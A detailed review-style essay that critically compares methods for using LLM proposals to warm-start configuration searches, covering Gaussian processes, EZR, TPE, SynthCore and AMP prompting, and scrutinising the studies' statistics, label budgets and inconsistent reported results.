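The classical searchers all use active learning. They update a model after each label and use it to choose the next row until the budget runs out, but here they return the best row they have labelled rather than the trained model.

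With only one tested configuration, a Gaussian process's best estimate (μ) and uncertainty (σ) are easy to calculate by hand. Say that higher scores are better, that untested configurations average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the first test gives 0.9. If ρ is the correlation between the tested configuration and a new one, the new one has

μ = 0.5 + ρ(0.9 − 0.5)

σ = 0.2 × √(1 − ρ²)

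The searcher then labels the row with the highest μ + κσ, known as the upper confidence bound.

| New configuration | ρ | μ | σ | Bound with κ = 1 | Bound with κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the tested one | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| Very different | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 1.34 |

With κ = 1, the search stays close to its first success, while with κ = 4 it tries the unfamiliar configuration because it could turn out to be much better. As labels accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the choice depends increasingly on the best estimates. The 2025 warm-start study also tested two other rules for choosing the next row: the probability of beating the best result so far, and the expected size of the improvement.

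The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE) doesn't predict outcomes directly. It models which settings are typical of good configurations and which are typical of the others:

1. Sort the labelled rows and split them into a small good group and a larger group of the rest.
2. In each group, place a small bump over every observed value of a setting and add the bumps together. The resulting curve shows how common each value is in that group.
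3. Label the row whose settings are most common in the good group relative to the rest.

EZR simplifies this idea further. Rayegan and Menzies (2025), in *Minimal Data, Maximum Clarity*, describe it as follows:

1. Label four random rows.
2. Sort all N labelled rows, put the top √N in a "best" group and the others in "rest".
3. For every unlabelled row, calculate how likely its settings are in each group, and divide the first likelihood by the second.
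4. Label the row with the highest ratio and go back to step 2.

With 16 labelled rows, for instance, four are in "best" and 12 in "rest". Suppose that six splitters appear in three of the four best rows and three of the 12 others, and that 17 counters appear in two of the four and three of the 12. For a new row with both values, the ratio is

(3/4 ÷ 3/12) × (2/4 ÷ 3/12) = 3 × 2 = 6

For continuous settings, EZR fits a bell curve to each group instead of counting. Multiplying the ratios treats the settings as independent (a "naive Bayes" model), so EZR can overlook a value that helps only in combination with another. The warm-start studies by Senthilkumar and Menzies use the same kind of ratio under the name "exploit", usually to continue the search after the LLM makes its proposals.

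EZR is a strong competitor despite its small size. According to Menzies and colleagues, its core takes about 80 lines of code, and with fewer than 100 labels EZR gets 85–95% of the way from a table's median row to its best row. The decision trees built from its labels use fewer than ten settings, even on tables with more than a thousand. Many of these searches are therefore easier than one would expect from the number of columns.

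EZR also has an advantage on MOOT. Its developers spent two years trying to improve how it chooses rows and tested it extensively on these tables, so its design partly reflects what works there. LLMs may have an advantage too, because the tables are public and could be in their training data.

### What random search achieves

The simplest rival labels n random rows and keeps the best. The chance that at least one of them is in the top share p of the table is 1 − (1 − p)^n. *SNEAK* (2021), a study of a search tool that consults people, rearranges this to give the number of draws needed for a confidence of c:

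n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

| Target | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| Top 8.3% | 35 |
| Top 5.9% (1 in 17) | 50 |
| Top 5% | 59 |
| Top 1% | 299 |

The SynthCore paper, in which Senthilkumar and Menzies combine proposals from many LLM sessions, uses this formula with p = 0.5/6, or 8.3%, but reports about 60 samples. The correct answer is log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.083), or about 35. Sixty is roughly right for the top 5%. *How Low Can You Go?* (2025) has the same formula and also gets "at least 60 samples", so the number may come from there. *Streamlining Software Reviews* (2024) uses 1 in 17 and gets about 49.

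A bigger problem is that the 8.3% is a share of the range of scores, but the formula needs a share of the rows. Senthilkumar and Menzies treat results within half a standard deviation of the best as equally good and assume that the scores span six standard deviations, so half a standard deviation is 8.3% of the range. If the scores followed a bell curve over that range, only about 0.5% of the rows would be that close to the best, and random search would need roughly 600 draws to find one. Random search will usually find a row in the top 8.3% of the ranking within 35 draws, but that row may still be clearly worse than the best one.

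Still, random search is hard to beat by a wide margin on many of these tables. In Srinivasan and Menzies' tests, where each method used 24 labels, the average Chebyshev distance across the 49 tables was 0.223 for random search and 0.195 for EZR.

### Deciding which methods did best

Every search depends partly on chance, so researchers usually compare two methods by running each one 20 times on the same table. Cliff's delta measures how far the two sets of results differ. It pairs every result from the first method with every result from the second, then subtracts the share of pairs in which the second method did better from the share in which the first did better.

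For example, suppose method A has distances of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.20, and method B has 0.13, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.25. Comparing each of A's distances with each of B's gives 16 pairs. A is lower in 13 and B in 3, so delta is (13 − 3) / 16 = 0.625. A delta of 0 means neither method tends to have the lower distance, and 1 means A always does. Srinivasan and Menzies ignore differences below 0.147.

The Scott–Knott procedure uses such comparisons to sort any number of methods into groups. It orders them by their average result and looks for the cut that separates the averages most, which is the one with the largest value of

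n₁(m₁ − m)² + n₂(m₂ − m)²

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, m₁ and m₂ their averages, and m the overall average. For four methods with average distances of 0.10, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.22, a cut in the middle gives 0.010 and the other two cuts give 0.005. The procedure keeps the middle cut only if Cliff's delta is large enough and a bootstrap test finds the difference significant. It then tries to split each half in the same way. If it can't separate 0.10 from 0.12, both methods are in the best group for that table.

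The groups are reliable only if the repeated runs are independent. The 2025 warm-start paper gives full results for one table, SS-A, where every Gaussian-process search has a standard deviation of 0.00 over its 20 runs. One of these searches scored 0.10 with 15 labels, 0.36 with 20 and 0.13 with 25. Such results would be very unlikely if each run had started from different random rows. The runs may have shared a starting point, in which case the 20 repeats amount to a single run and the test greatly overstates how certain the ranking is. In the same table, a Gaussian process with a median of 0.09 was left out of the best group, while another method with the same median and more variable results was included.

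### How scoring can mislead

Studies often report the share of tables on which a method reached the best group. That share depends on which other methods were in the comparison. Suppose methods A and B average 0.10 and 0.13 over 20 runs each, where lower is better, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference isn't significant (p ≈ 0.07), so both are in the best group. Now add method C, which averages 0.14. The best cut puts A on one side and B and C on the other, and with 40 runs on that side the difference becomes significant (p ≈ 0.01). B drops out of the best group although its results haven't changed.

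When Srinivasan and Menzies added an eleventh method to their study, each of the other ten reached the best group on fewer of the 49 tables. AMP-4, an LLM method, fell from 44 tables to 39, and random search fell from 23 to 19, although their average distances did not change.

A change in the methods compared may also explain a discrepancy between the two earlier studies. In the 2025 paper, the Gaussian process with the upper confidence bound reached the best group on 50% of the high-dimensional tables, but the SynthCore paper's reprint of these "prior results" gives 100%. The reprint leaves out the two other Gaussian-process rules, and its percentages are consistent with about 15 tables, compared with 18 in the original. The SynthCore paper doesn't explain the change. These percentages therefore can't be compared across papers, or even across versions of the same comparison.

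Reaching the best group can also be easy, since random search did so on 23 of 49 tables. Four of the high-dimensional tables come from the same simulator of NASA projects, so a method that suits that simulator can add all four to its total.

Rayegan and Menzies object that ranks don't show how far apart the methods are. They prefer a score that is 0 for the median row and 100 for the best row in the table. If the median row has a distance of 0.50 and the best 0.10, a result of 0.20 scores 75. This score can also hide differences if it treats near-best results as perfect. In tests of four versions of two older search methods by Menzies and colleagues, three versions scored 100 on 11 of 20 tables. Without that rounding, no result scored 100. A fair report gives both the groups and the average distances.

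Unequal label budgets can also produce false wins, because even random search does better with more labels. It has a 21% chance of finding a row in the top 1% with 24 labels, and a 42% chance with 55. By Srinivasan and Menzies' count, SynthCore used about 55 different labels per run, more than double the 24 they allow. Budgets also vary widely between studies, and *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) allows up to 200.

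Extra labels matter less once a search has a reasonable number. For a simple method that comes with MOOT, Menzies and colleagues report that the score rose only from 68 with 40 labels to 73 with 160, on a scale where 0 is the average row and 100 the best. But many LLM warm-start tests use 30 labels or fewer, where a few more can still make a real difference. Rayegan and Menzies avoided unequal label counts by giving EZR, random search and two established optimisers 50 labels each, and then 200 each. A method's label count has to include any labels used for examples in the prompt. The number of different rows it labelled should also be reported, because several LLM proposals can have the same nearest row.

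Even with equal budgets, a comparison can make an LLM look good by leaving out a strong method that doesn't use one. In Srinivasan and Menzies' tests, the single-prompt warm start easily beat random search, with an average distance of 0.196 against 0.223. But EZR scored 0.195 without an LLM, in a fraction of a second. A comparison with random search alone would have made the LLM seem responsible for the improvement.

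Such omissions seem to be common. Senthilkumar and Menzies cite a 2024 review by Hou and colleagues that covered 229 software engineering papers using LLMs. Only 13 of those papers (5.7%) compared the LLMs with other approaches. For most of the rest, nobody knows whether an older, cheaper method would have done just as well.

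## LLM proposals as starting points for a search

In January 2025, Senthilkumar and Menzies tested a warm start that needs only one LLM prompt per search. The LLM proposes the initial configurations, but the search still relies on their measured outcomes.

### How the single-prompt warm start works

1. Pick four random rows and look up their outcomes.
2. Rank the four by Chebyshev distance. Call the top two "best" and the other two "rest".
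3. Show these rows to the LLM, with each variable's name and type. For numbers, add the median, standard deviation and range. For categories, add how often each value occurs.
4. Ask the LLM for two better configurations and two poorer ones.
5. Replace each proposal with the nearest recorded row and look up that row's outcomes.
6. Continue with a classical search until the labels run out.

For the stream processor in the previous section, the prompt might contain a good row with a wait of 10 and 6 splitters, and a bad row with a wait of 10,000 and 1 splitter. An LLM could guess from the values that short waits are better, and from the names that more workers raise throughput. It might then propose a wait of 5 with 6 splitters and 18 counters.

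Asking the LLM for poor configurations as well as good ones is useful because the search that follows learns from the contrast between them. If a configuration proposed as better turns out to be slow, the search groups it with the poor ones.

### Results for few, medium and many inputs

Senthilkumar and Menzies ran the method on 49 MOOT datasets with Gemini 1.5 Pro, repeating each search 20 times with budgets of up to 30 labels. After the LLM's proposals, the search used one of two rules to choose which rows to label next. "Exploit" is the ratio rule that EZR uses. "Explore" picks rows that seem to fit both the best group and the rest, because labeling them would reduce uncertainty the most.

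The table shows the percentage of datasets on which each method reached the best group.

| Start | Search | Few inputs | Medium | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | Exploit | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| Random | Exploit | 27 | 21 | 17 |
| LLM | Explore | 9 | 14 | 17 |
| Random | Explore | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Random | Gaussian process, upper confidence bound | 45 | 36 | 50 |
| Random | Gaussian process, expected improvement | 45 | 36 | 44 |
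| Random | Gaussian process, probability of improvement | 9 | 36 | 39 |
| – | Random rows only | 36 | 14 | 11 |

Starting from LLM proposals and then searching with the exploit strategy beat every other method on datasets with a small or medium number of inputs. On datasets with many inputs, all three Gaussian-process searches did better. Senthilkumar and Menzies concluded that LLMs become less effective on high-dimensional problems, where Bayesian methods perform best.

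The percentages don't measure how much better the configurations were. SS-A, which has three inputs, is the only dataset with published distances. With 15 labels, the median distance was 0.07 with the LLM start and 0.09 with a random start that used the same rule. With 25 labels, both were 0.08. On this dataset, the LLM start saved some labels but didn't lead to a better final configuration.

The LLM start may also have had the advantage of extra labels. It needs four labels for the prompt and up to four more for the proposals, but Senthilkumar and Menzies list only four for the whole start. If they left out the four for the prompt, a search reported as using 15 labels used up to 19.

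### The start and the search method changed together

The LLM start lost to the Gaussian process on datasets with many inputs, but those two searches differed in more than their starting points. This is the relevant part of the results, arranged by start and search method:

| | Exploit | Gaussian process (upper confidence bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 17% | 50% |
| LLM start | 33% | not tested |

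With exploit, starting from the LLM's proposals reached the best group about twice as often as starting at random. From a random start, the Gaussian process reached it about three times as often as exploit. Senthilkumar and Menzies did not test a Gaussian process that started from the LLM's proposals, so the LLM may have proposed good configurations that exploit failed to build on. If that combination had clearly beaten 50%, the proposals would have been useful and the search rule would have been the weak part. If it had scored 50% or less, the proposals would have added nothing to a strong search.

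With few inputs, switching the rule from exploit to explore cut the LLM start's share from 100% to 9%. Senthilkumar and Menzies suggest that the LLM had already resolved the doubtful cases, leaving none for explore to pick. But explore did just as badly from a random start, so a simpler explanation is that it's a poor rule when labels are this scarce.

Exploit may do poorly on tables with many inputs. After 25 labels, its best group contains five rows. On a table with 23 inputs, it must estimate the typical value and spread of each input from those five rows, then multiply 23 ratios that may be mostly noise. It might therefore lose the benefit of a good start.

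The LLM's contribution also seems to shrink. Under exploit, its lead over a random start fell from 73 percentage points with few inputs to 29 and then 16 as the number of inputs grew. This isn't conclusive, because a search that can't keep up with the Gaussian process drops out of the best group however well it started.

The percentages are also based on few datasets. Of the 18 datasets with many inputs, they correspond to 6 for the LLM start, 3 for the random start with exploit and 9 for the Gaussian process. Neither three-dataset gap is statistically significant, and the four tables from the NASA simulator could account for either one.

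In a November 2026 follow-up that didn't use Gaussian processes, Srinivasan and Menzies found no such drop. The single-prompt start reached the best group on 11 of 15 datasets with few inputs, 12 of 17 with a medium number and 13 of 17 with many. A random start with the same rule did almost as well, reaching it on 10, 13 and 11 datasets. The follow-up isn't an exact repeat, because it used a different LLM and counted all eight starting labels, but it casts doubt on both the decline with many inputs and the large benefit with few.

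*LLINBO* (2025) reports the missing type of comparison, between two searches that both use a Gaussian process and differ only in whether the first points are proposed by an LLM or chosen at random. However, its test functions have only six or eight inputs. The database study by Li and colleagues, with its 20 knobs, is closer to the high-dimensional case. GPT-4-Turbo's proposals sped up the search in that study, but GPT-4o's harmed it. LLM proposals can therefore speed up a Bayesian search with many inputs, but one database is too little to show how often they do.

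### Conflicting accounts of the 2025 results

The 2025 results are inconsistent about how many datasets fall into each of the three groups. The text gives 12, 14 and 19 (45 in total), the captions give 12, 16 and 19, and the list of datasets marks 16, 13 and 20. The percentages fit 11, 14 and 18 (43 in total), so six of the 49 datasets seem to be missing from the results.

Senthilkumar and Menzies reprinted the results in their 2026 paper on SynthCore, with different percentages:

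| Method | Few inputs, 2025 and reprint | Medium | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM start, exploit | 100 → 100 | 50 → 64 | 33 → 53 |
| Random start, exploit | 27 → 73 | 21 → 45 | 17 → 47 |
| Gaussian process (upper confidence bound) | 45 → 55 | 36 → 64 | 50 → 100 |
| Random rows only | 36 → 36 | 14 → 27 | 11 → 0 |

The reprint's smaller set of methods may explain some of the changes. The reprint also shows a smaller advantage for the LLM start over a random start when there are many inputs. The difference between 53% and 47% is probably one dataset out of 15. In both versions, the LLM start does at least slightly better than a random start with the same rule, but the size of the advantage differs widely between them.

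Later summaries understated how well the LLM start performed. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) wrote in *Beyond the Prompt* that on high-dimensional data LLMs were "often performing worse than random sampling", but the original results don't support this. The LLM start with exploit reached the best group on 33% of the high-dimensional datasets, compared with 11% for random sampling. It reached one of the top three groups on 61%, compared with 23% for random sampling. In the reprint, random sampling has no first places on these datasets.

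### Are there too few public examples?

Senthilkumar and Menzies suggest that LLMs propose poor configurations when their training data contains few good solutions to similar problems. Programmers have published countless working websites, so an LLM has seen many ways to build one. Public examples of well-configured cloud systems are much rarer. The XOMO simulations of NASA projects are an extreme case. Many publications discuss the simulations' settings, but Senthilkumar and Menzies know of none that identifies a clearly best combination.

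Scarcity can't fully explain this, because they also say that LLMs make good proposals for uncommon problems with few inputs. This is probably because the four scored rows give the LLM more information when there are only three settings. With 23 settings, four rows give it almost no information about most of them, so it has to rely on what it already knows. A lack of public examples would then do far more harm on wide tables. This fits the results of Ma and colleagues, whose LLMs lost their lead on tables with 30 obscurely named columns.

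In the SynthCore paper, Senthilkumar and Menzies add that GPT-o1 gave results similar to Gemini's, so the problem was probably not specific to one model. They also tried reducing the number of inputs by building new features, and the LLM start still did poorly. The number of inputs could still have been the problem, because a feature built from several old ones rarely has a familiar name, so the change may have removed useful knowledge along with the extra columns.

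The 2025 study didn't test the scarcity explanation, but several simple experiments could:

- **Hide the names.** Run the same searches with the variables renamed "x1", "x2" and so on. If the LLM's advantage comes from knowledge, most of it should disappear.
- **Swap the labels on the examples.** Call the good rows bad and the bad rows good. If the proposals hardly change, the LLM is ignoring the measurements. *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026) cites a study in which LLM agents that design experiments were insensitive to shuffled outcomes.
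- **Match the number of inputs.** Compare a well-documented database with an obscure simulator that has equally many settings. MOOT can't easily provide this comparison, because, as Srinivasan and Menzies acknowledge, the number of inputs varies together with the subject, the size of the table and the types of variables.
- **Supply the missing knowledge.** If scarcity is the cause, good documentation or an expert's advice should help most on the unfamiliar problems. *Beyond the Prompt* sets out a plan for such experiments.

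Each of these should use the same search method after every start, and at least one of those methods should be a Gaussian process.

### LLM starts in Bayesian optimisation

Researchers have used LLMs to propose starting points for Bayesian optimisation since at least 2024, when *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization* introduced LLAMBO, which used GPT-3.5 to tune machine-learning programs. LLAMBO needed only a description of the data and of the settings to tune for its first proposals, whereas the single-prompt warm start also needed scored examples.

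*Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov, 2025) repeated the experiments with Llama 3.1 70B. Searches that began with the LLM's proposals had lower regret (the gap between the best result so far and the best possible one) than searches that began with random points or with either of two designs that spread points evenly over the range of settings. These searches did best when the prompt gave a full description of the problem. This is good evidence that the LLM's knowledge matters, because the same model made the proposals with and without the description.

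The public tuning tasks used five well-known datasets, including the iris and breast tumour data, so the LLM's training data may have included settings that work well on them. The tasks also had few settings to tune, and the original LLAMBO paper describes them as relatively low-dimensional. The results therefore don't show whether the benefit lasts with 20 or 30 settings.

Starting points need to be varied as well as informed. Rychert and colleagues found that the LLM's proposals were about as diverse as those from Latin hypercube sampling, one of the evenly spread designs. Proposals that are too similar, like GPT-4o's for the database, leave most of the range untested. *Default Machine Learning Hyperparameters Do Not Provide Informative Initialization for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports a similar problem with starting points near a program's default settings. An LLM that proposes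 small variations on the defaults is therefore unlikely to help much, even if the defaults are sensible.

Warm starts can help a standard Bayesian search when they are based on good knowledge, whether or not that knowledge comes from an LLM. In *An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation* (2026), two well-chosen starting points beat ten random ones on most benchmarks. The benefit was largest early in the search, and the random start did better on a few benchmarks. This makes it plausible that good LLM proposals would also have helped the Gaussian process in the 2025 study.

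LLMs are better at suggesting where to search than at predicting the result of each test, so an LLM that is a poor source of labels can still provide a useful starting point. When Rychert and colleagues used the LLM to predict results, it was less accurate than conventional models and too confident. *Bayesian Optimization with Rich Auxiliary Information via LLMs* (2026) compared the two uses directly, with no measurements in the prompt. The LLM's predictions for individual settings were very noisy, but when asked where the best settings were likely to be, it suggested areas that performed well. Searches that used those locations also found better settings.

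An LLM can also be useful after the search has started. On all three test functions in *LLINBO*, two methods that kept using GPT-5 mini's suggestions and checked them with a Gaussian process beat a search that used the LLM only for the first points. All the methods started from the same points, so the later suggestions must have helped.

### What chemistry adds

Chemistry shows more clearly how prior knowledge affects LLM proposals, because some reactions are much better documented than others. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 LLMs with six versions of Bayesian optimisation on six sets of reactions. Each search ran for 20 rounds, and the LLMs saw all earlier results before choosing the next reaction, so the experiment tested them as complete search methods, not just as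 a source of starting points.

On two of the more difficult datasets, Anthropic and OpenAI models found significantly better reactions than Bayesian optimisation. The LLMs' advantage grew with the complexity of the problem and was largest when good conditions made up less than 5% of the options. Where good conditions were common, even random search did very well.

MacKnight and colleagues recommend LLMs for "high-dimensional categorical problems", but their datasets have only three to five variables. The difficulty comes from the number of options for each variable. The most complex set has four variables, with 3, 4, 16 and 24 options. An LLM reads these as four named choices. Half of the Bayesian searches instead used one column for each option, which gives 47 columns and no information about which chemicals are similar. The other half used measured or calculated properties of the molecules,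 which helped on some datasets and hurt on others. These results show that an LLM can do well when each variable has many familiar options, but not that it can handle 20 or 30 variables.

The LLMs also did well on amide coupling, a common reaction, even though the dataset was probably too recent to be in their training data. This suggests that they relied more on general chemical knowledge than on memorised results. They were less reliable on the Chan–Lam reaction, which chemists have studied less. This fits the scarcity explanation, but the Chan–Lam dataset was also the only one with two objectives and with repeated measurements that could conflict.

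MacKnight and colleagues then put the full Chan–Lam paper in the prompt, and several LLMs improved substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash overtook Bayesian optimisation when the repeated measurements were combined in the strictest way. The number of variables had not changed, so knowledge must have made the difference. However, the dataset came from that same paper, which was about finding the best conditions for this reaction, so the prompt may have contained something close to the answer. Using a general textbook instead would be a fairer test.

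Chemists disagree about whether to use LLMs for reactions with little published precedent. MacKnight and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimisation for these reactions, unless the LLM can be given relevant papers. A 2025 review, *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation*, lists sparse literature knowledge among the situations where LLMs may have an advantage. The Chan–Lam results favour MacKnight and colleagues' more cautious advice.

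In *Synthesizing like a chemist*, an LLM used a collection of published materials research, rather than its memory, to propose the range of conditions to search and the first conditions to test. With the same number of samples, starting from the LLM's proposals led to better combinations of the objectives than starting from Latin hypercube sampling. Researchers can check the collection to see whether a poor proposal came from missing literature or from how the LLM used the literature. In *LILO* (2025), the prior knowledge comes from a decision-maker, who describes what they expect to work, and an LLM turns the description into starting points. Good descriptions significantly improved the search.

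None of these studies varied the number of inputs while holding the LLM's knowledge of them constant, so they are stronger evidence that this knowledge matters than that the number of inputs is unimportant.

### When the guesses count as data

LLM guesses can also give a head start to a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns only from the results of the options it picks. A shopping site might use one to decide which offer to show each customer. At first the program has no information about the customers, so many of its choices are poor.

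Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024), in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, used an LLM to simulate people's preferences and trained a bandit on them before it interacted with real users. This reduced regret, the total loss from not always choosing the best option. One of their two experiments used real survey data. The other used an LLM to judge the choices, so it is weaker evidence of how people would respond.

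Wrong guesses do more harm here than in a search for good settings, because the bandit learns from the simulated preferences as if they were real. Suppose a site wants to know whether most users prefer version A of a page, and 40% of real users do, but 60% of an LLM's 1,000 simulated users do. If the bandit gives simulated and real answers equal weight, it needs 1,000 real answers before its estimate falls to 50%, compared with 100 if it had started with only 100 simulated users.

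*Robustness of LLM-Initialized Bandits for Recommendation Under Noisy Priors* measured how many wrong preferences such a start can tolerate. The study deliberately reversed some of the simulated preferences in three tasks based on surveys:

| Preferences reversed | Effect of the LLM start |
|---|---|
| Up to 30% | Still helped |
| About 40% | No advantage |
| More than 50% | Worse than no warm start |

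Replacing preferences with random ones did much less harm than reversing them. Beyond a certain point, more simulated data could reinforce the LLM's bias, as in the example. These thresholds are for errors added to the LLM's existing mistakes, so they aren't a general limit on its error rate. They do suggest that a developer should compare a sample of simulated preferences with those of real people before generating thousands more.

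One way to limit the harm from an LLM's errors is to treat its knowledge as a starting estimate that real feedback can correct. *LLM-PriorCB* does this for options described in text, and leaves the choices to a bandit that tracks its uncertainty. Using an LLM for every decision may not be worth the cost. In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, simple bandits using numerical representations of the text were at least as accurate as LLM-based ones, and far cheaper.

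## Ways to improve LLM proposals when there are many settings

The single-prompt warm start relies on one answer from the LLM. If that answer is wrong for a table with 23 settings, the search uses measured labels on bad proposals before anything can correct the mistake. In March 2026, Senthilkumar and Menzies proposed SynthCore, which prompts the LLM many times and keeps the best result.

### Asking many times

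SynthCore works as follows:

1. Measure a set of starting rows.
2. Open a new LLM session with no memory of the others. Show it the variable names and a few measured rows, split into a better and a worse half, and ask for something better.
3. Replace the proposal with the nearest recorded row and measure that row.
4. Repeat with different examples, then return the best row measured in any session.

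Other methods query an LLM many times and take a majority vote, which makes sense when a question has one right answer. In a search, a rare proposal can be the best one, and measuring it will show whether it is. If each session had a 10% chance of finding an excellent row, 15 independent sessions would have a 79% chance of finding at least one. Sessions with the same LLM aren't independent, though, because they share its systematic errors. Each extra proposal also requires another label.

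Senthilkumar and Menzies tested SynthCore on 49 datasets with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows how often each method reached the best group.

| Method | Few inputs | Medium | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthCore | 86% | 85% | 71% |
| Gaussian process (upper confidence bound) | 43% | 77% | 68% |
| Random start, exploit | 71% | 69% | 16% |
| Tree-structured Parzen Estimator | 7% | 39% | 32% |
| Random rows only | 7% | 31% | 0% |

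They conclude that repeated prompting solves the problem with many inputs that they found in 2025, but SynthCore's lead over the Gaussian process is too small to support that conclusion. Nearly all the percentages in the last column fit a total of 19 datasets, so each dataset accounts for about five percentage points, and the lead is less than one dataset.

The label budgets make even this lead doubtful. Senthilkumar and Menzies report a budget of 20 labels, but their formula gives at least 52 with the settings they list (12 starting rows and 20 sessions). In a later recount, Srinivasan and Menzies found 16 starting rows and 15 sessions with four proposals each, for a total of 76 measurements covering about 55 different rows. If the Gaussian process really had 20 labels, SynthCore needed almost three times as many to match it.

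The study also can't show how much the repetition helped, because SynthCore and the single-prompt warm start were never ranked together. The single prompt's scores are reprinted from the 2025 results, which compared it with a different set of methods.

Srinivasan and Menzies later ran a smaller version of SynthCore with 16 starting rows and three sessions. It used about 26 different labels and reached the best group on 23 of 49 datasets. AMP-4, which checks the LLM's proposals, reached it on 39 datasets, the single-prompt warm start on 34, and EZR on 32. These three methods each used at most 24 labels.

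This contradicts the SynthCore paper's remark that three to five sessions provide most of the benefit. But the small version had no labels left for a search after its proposals, while the single-prompt start had 16. The result shows that a few more prompts are a poor substitute for a search. Three prompts might still beat one if both were followed by a search, but neither study tested this.

### Adding knowledge and checking proposals

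In the main part of their November 2026 study, Srinivasan and Menzies tested whether an LLM proposes better configurations when it has more knowledge. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 49 datasets with 20 runs each. Every LLM method had 24 labels and followed the same steps as the single-prompt warm start, in which the LLM proposes two good and two poor configurations and exploit then chooses the remaining rows.

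Adaptive Multi-Stage Prompting (AMP) draws on the LLM's own knowledge. It has three versions:

- **AMP-2** asks the LLM to analyse the settings and their tradeoffs, and then to propose configurations.
- **AMP-3** also asks it to write down rules that a sensible configuration should follow, before it proposes any.
- **AMP-4** then gives the LLM each proposal separately, asks whether it breaks any of the rules, and replaces it with a revised version if it does.

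A second group of methods brings in outside knowledge. One method retrieves relevant passages from manuals and other documents and adds them to the prompt. In another, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator first measures ten rows, and the LLM summarises what the better ones have in common. A third combines the two. Measuring the ten rows uses ten of the 24 labels, which leaves only six for the final search.

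| Method | Best group (of 49) | Few inputs (of 15) | Medium (of 17) | Many (of 17) | Average Chebyshev distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP-4 | 44 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 0.186 |
| Single-prompt warm start | 36 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 0.196 |
| AMP-2 | 36 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 0.197 |
| AMP-3 | 36 | 10 | 14 | 12 | 0.199 |
| EZR | 34 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 0.195 |
| Scouting | 33 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 0.196 |
| Scouting and documents | 33 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0.196 |
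| Documents | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0.197 |
| Random search | 23 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 0.223 |

(The table leaves out recursive random projection, a sampling method that did worse than random search.)

Only AMP-4 clearly improved on the single prompt. A sign test on the gap between 44 and 36 wins gives a p-value between 0.008 and 0.10, depending on how many datasets the single prompt won and AMP-4 lost. Some luck is likely, because AMP-4 is the best of six new variants and several of the datasets are closely related. The improvement is also modest, as AMP-4's worst shortfall on any objective averaged one percentage point less than the single prompt's.

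AMP-4 reached the best group on 16 of the 17 datasets with many inputs, which is good evidence that it copes with up to 38 inputs. Srinivasan and Menzies write that checking matters most with many inputs, but the comparison with the single prompt provides very little evidence that checking becomes more valuable as inputs are added. AMP-4 reached the best group on two more datasets than the single prompt when there were few inputs, three more when there were a medium number, and three more when there were many.

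Documents seemed to help less on wider tables, improving results on 9 of 17 datasets, compared with 12 of 15 for narrower tables. Srinivasan and Menzies favour the explanation that a manual may describe each setting well but not how to combine a dozen of them. With so few datasets, however, a difference of this size could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.15).

### Why stating rules was not enough

AMP-3 and AMP-4 both prompt the LLM for rules, yet AMP-3 did no better than a prompt without rules. Srinivasan and Menzies attribute this to the LLM stating rules without following them. For example, an LLM might write that a database's caches must fit in memory together, and then propose caches that don't. With 23 settings, four proposals contain 92 values, and AMP-3 requires all of them in one answer. AMP-4 lets the LLM look at one configuration at a time and correct it before the search uses a label on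 it.

This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. Srinivasan and Menzies don't report how often AMP-3's proposals broke the rules or how many proposals AMP-4 changed. If violations were rare, something else must have caused the improvement.

Asking the LLM to reconsider its proposals may help even without the rules. AMP-4 also checks the two deliberately poor proposals, so it may turn one or both into reasonable configurations and give the search more than two good starting points. Two more versions of the method would help separate these explanations: one that asks the LLM to reconsider each proposal without showing it the rules, and one that checks only the two good proposals.

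AMP-4 also doesn't test whether the rules are true. If the LLM produces a false rule, such as "a larger buffer is always faster", the check will enforce it on every proposal. Catching that kind of error requires experts or measurements.

### Rules that experts have reviewed

Srinivasan and Menzies also asked human experts to correct the LLM's rules. Nine experts with 2 to 30 years of experience covered eight tasks. The LLM wrote up to ten claims about each task, and the expert marked each one as valid, invalid, uncertain or in need of changes. The expert then answered emailed questions, such as why a configuration that the LLM predicted would do well had done badly. The rules then stayed fixed for 20 searches.

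The experts accepted 47 of the 61 claims unchanged, changed eight, rejected one and were unsure about five. In the rejected claim, the LLM advised that a PostgreSQL database that doesn't force its data to disk should keep another safeguard on to reduce the risk of corruption. The expert replied that this made no sense with the first safeguard off.

| Method | Best group (of 8 tasks) |
|---|---|
| Expert-reviewed rules | 7 |
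| EZR | 7 |
| Single-prompt warm start | 6 |
| AMP-4 | 5 |
| AMP-3 | 5 |
| Random search | 3 |

EZR did as well as the expert-reviewed rules by this count, without an LLM or an expert. The expert-reviewed rules had better median results, with a lower Chebyshev distance than either EZR or the single prompt on seven tasks and a tie on the eighth. On XOMO Flight, a simulation with 23 inputs, the expert confirmed only two rules, and the median distance was 0.114, compared with 0.117 for AMP-4, 0.123 for EZR and 0.124 for the single prompt. On a software requirements planning task, two experts approved different sets of rules, but both sets led to the same median result.

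AMP-4 was in the best group on five of eight tasks, a smaller share than its earlier 44 of 49. On LLVM, a compiler, and on a life-expectancy dataset, its median was at least as good as EZR's, but a few bad runs raised its average enough to push it out of the best group. Neither dataset is among the 49 that the earlier warm-start studies used. Eight tasks are too few to rank the methods, but AMP-4's advantage may be less dependable on new problems.

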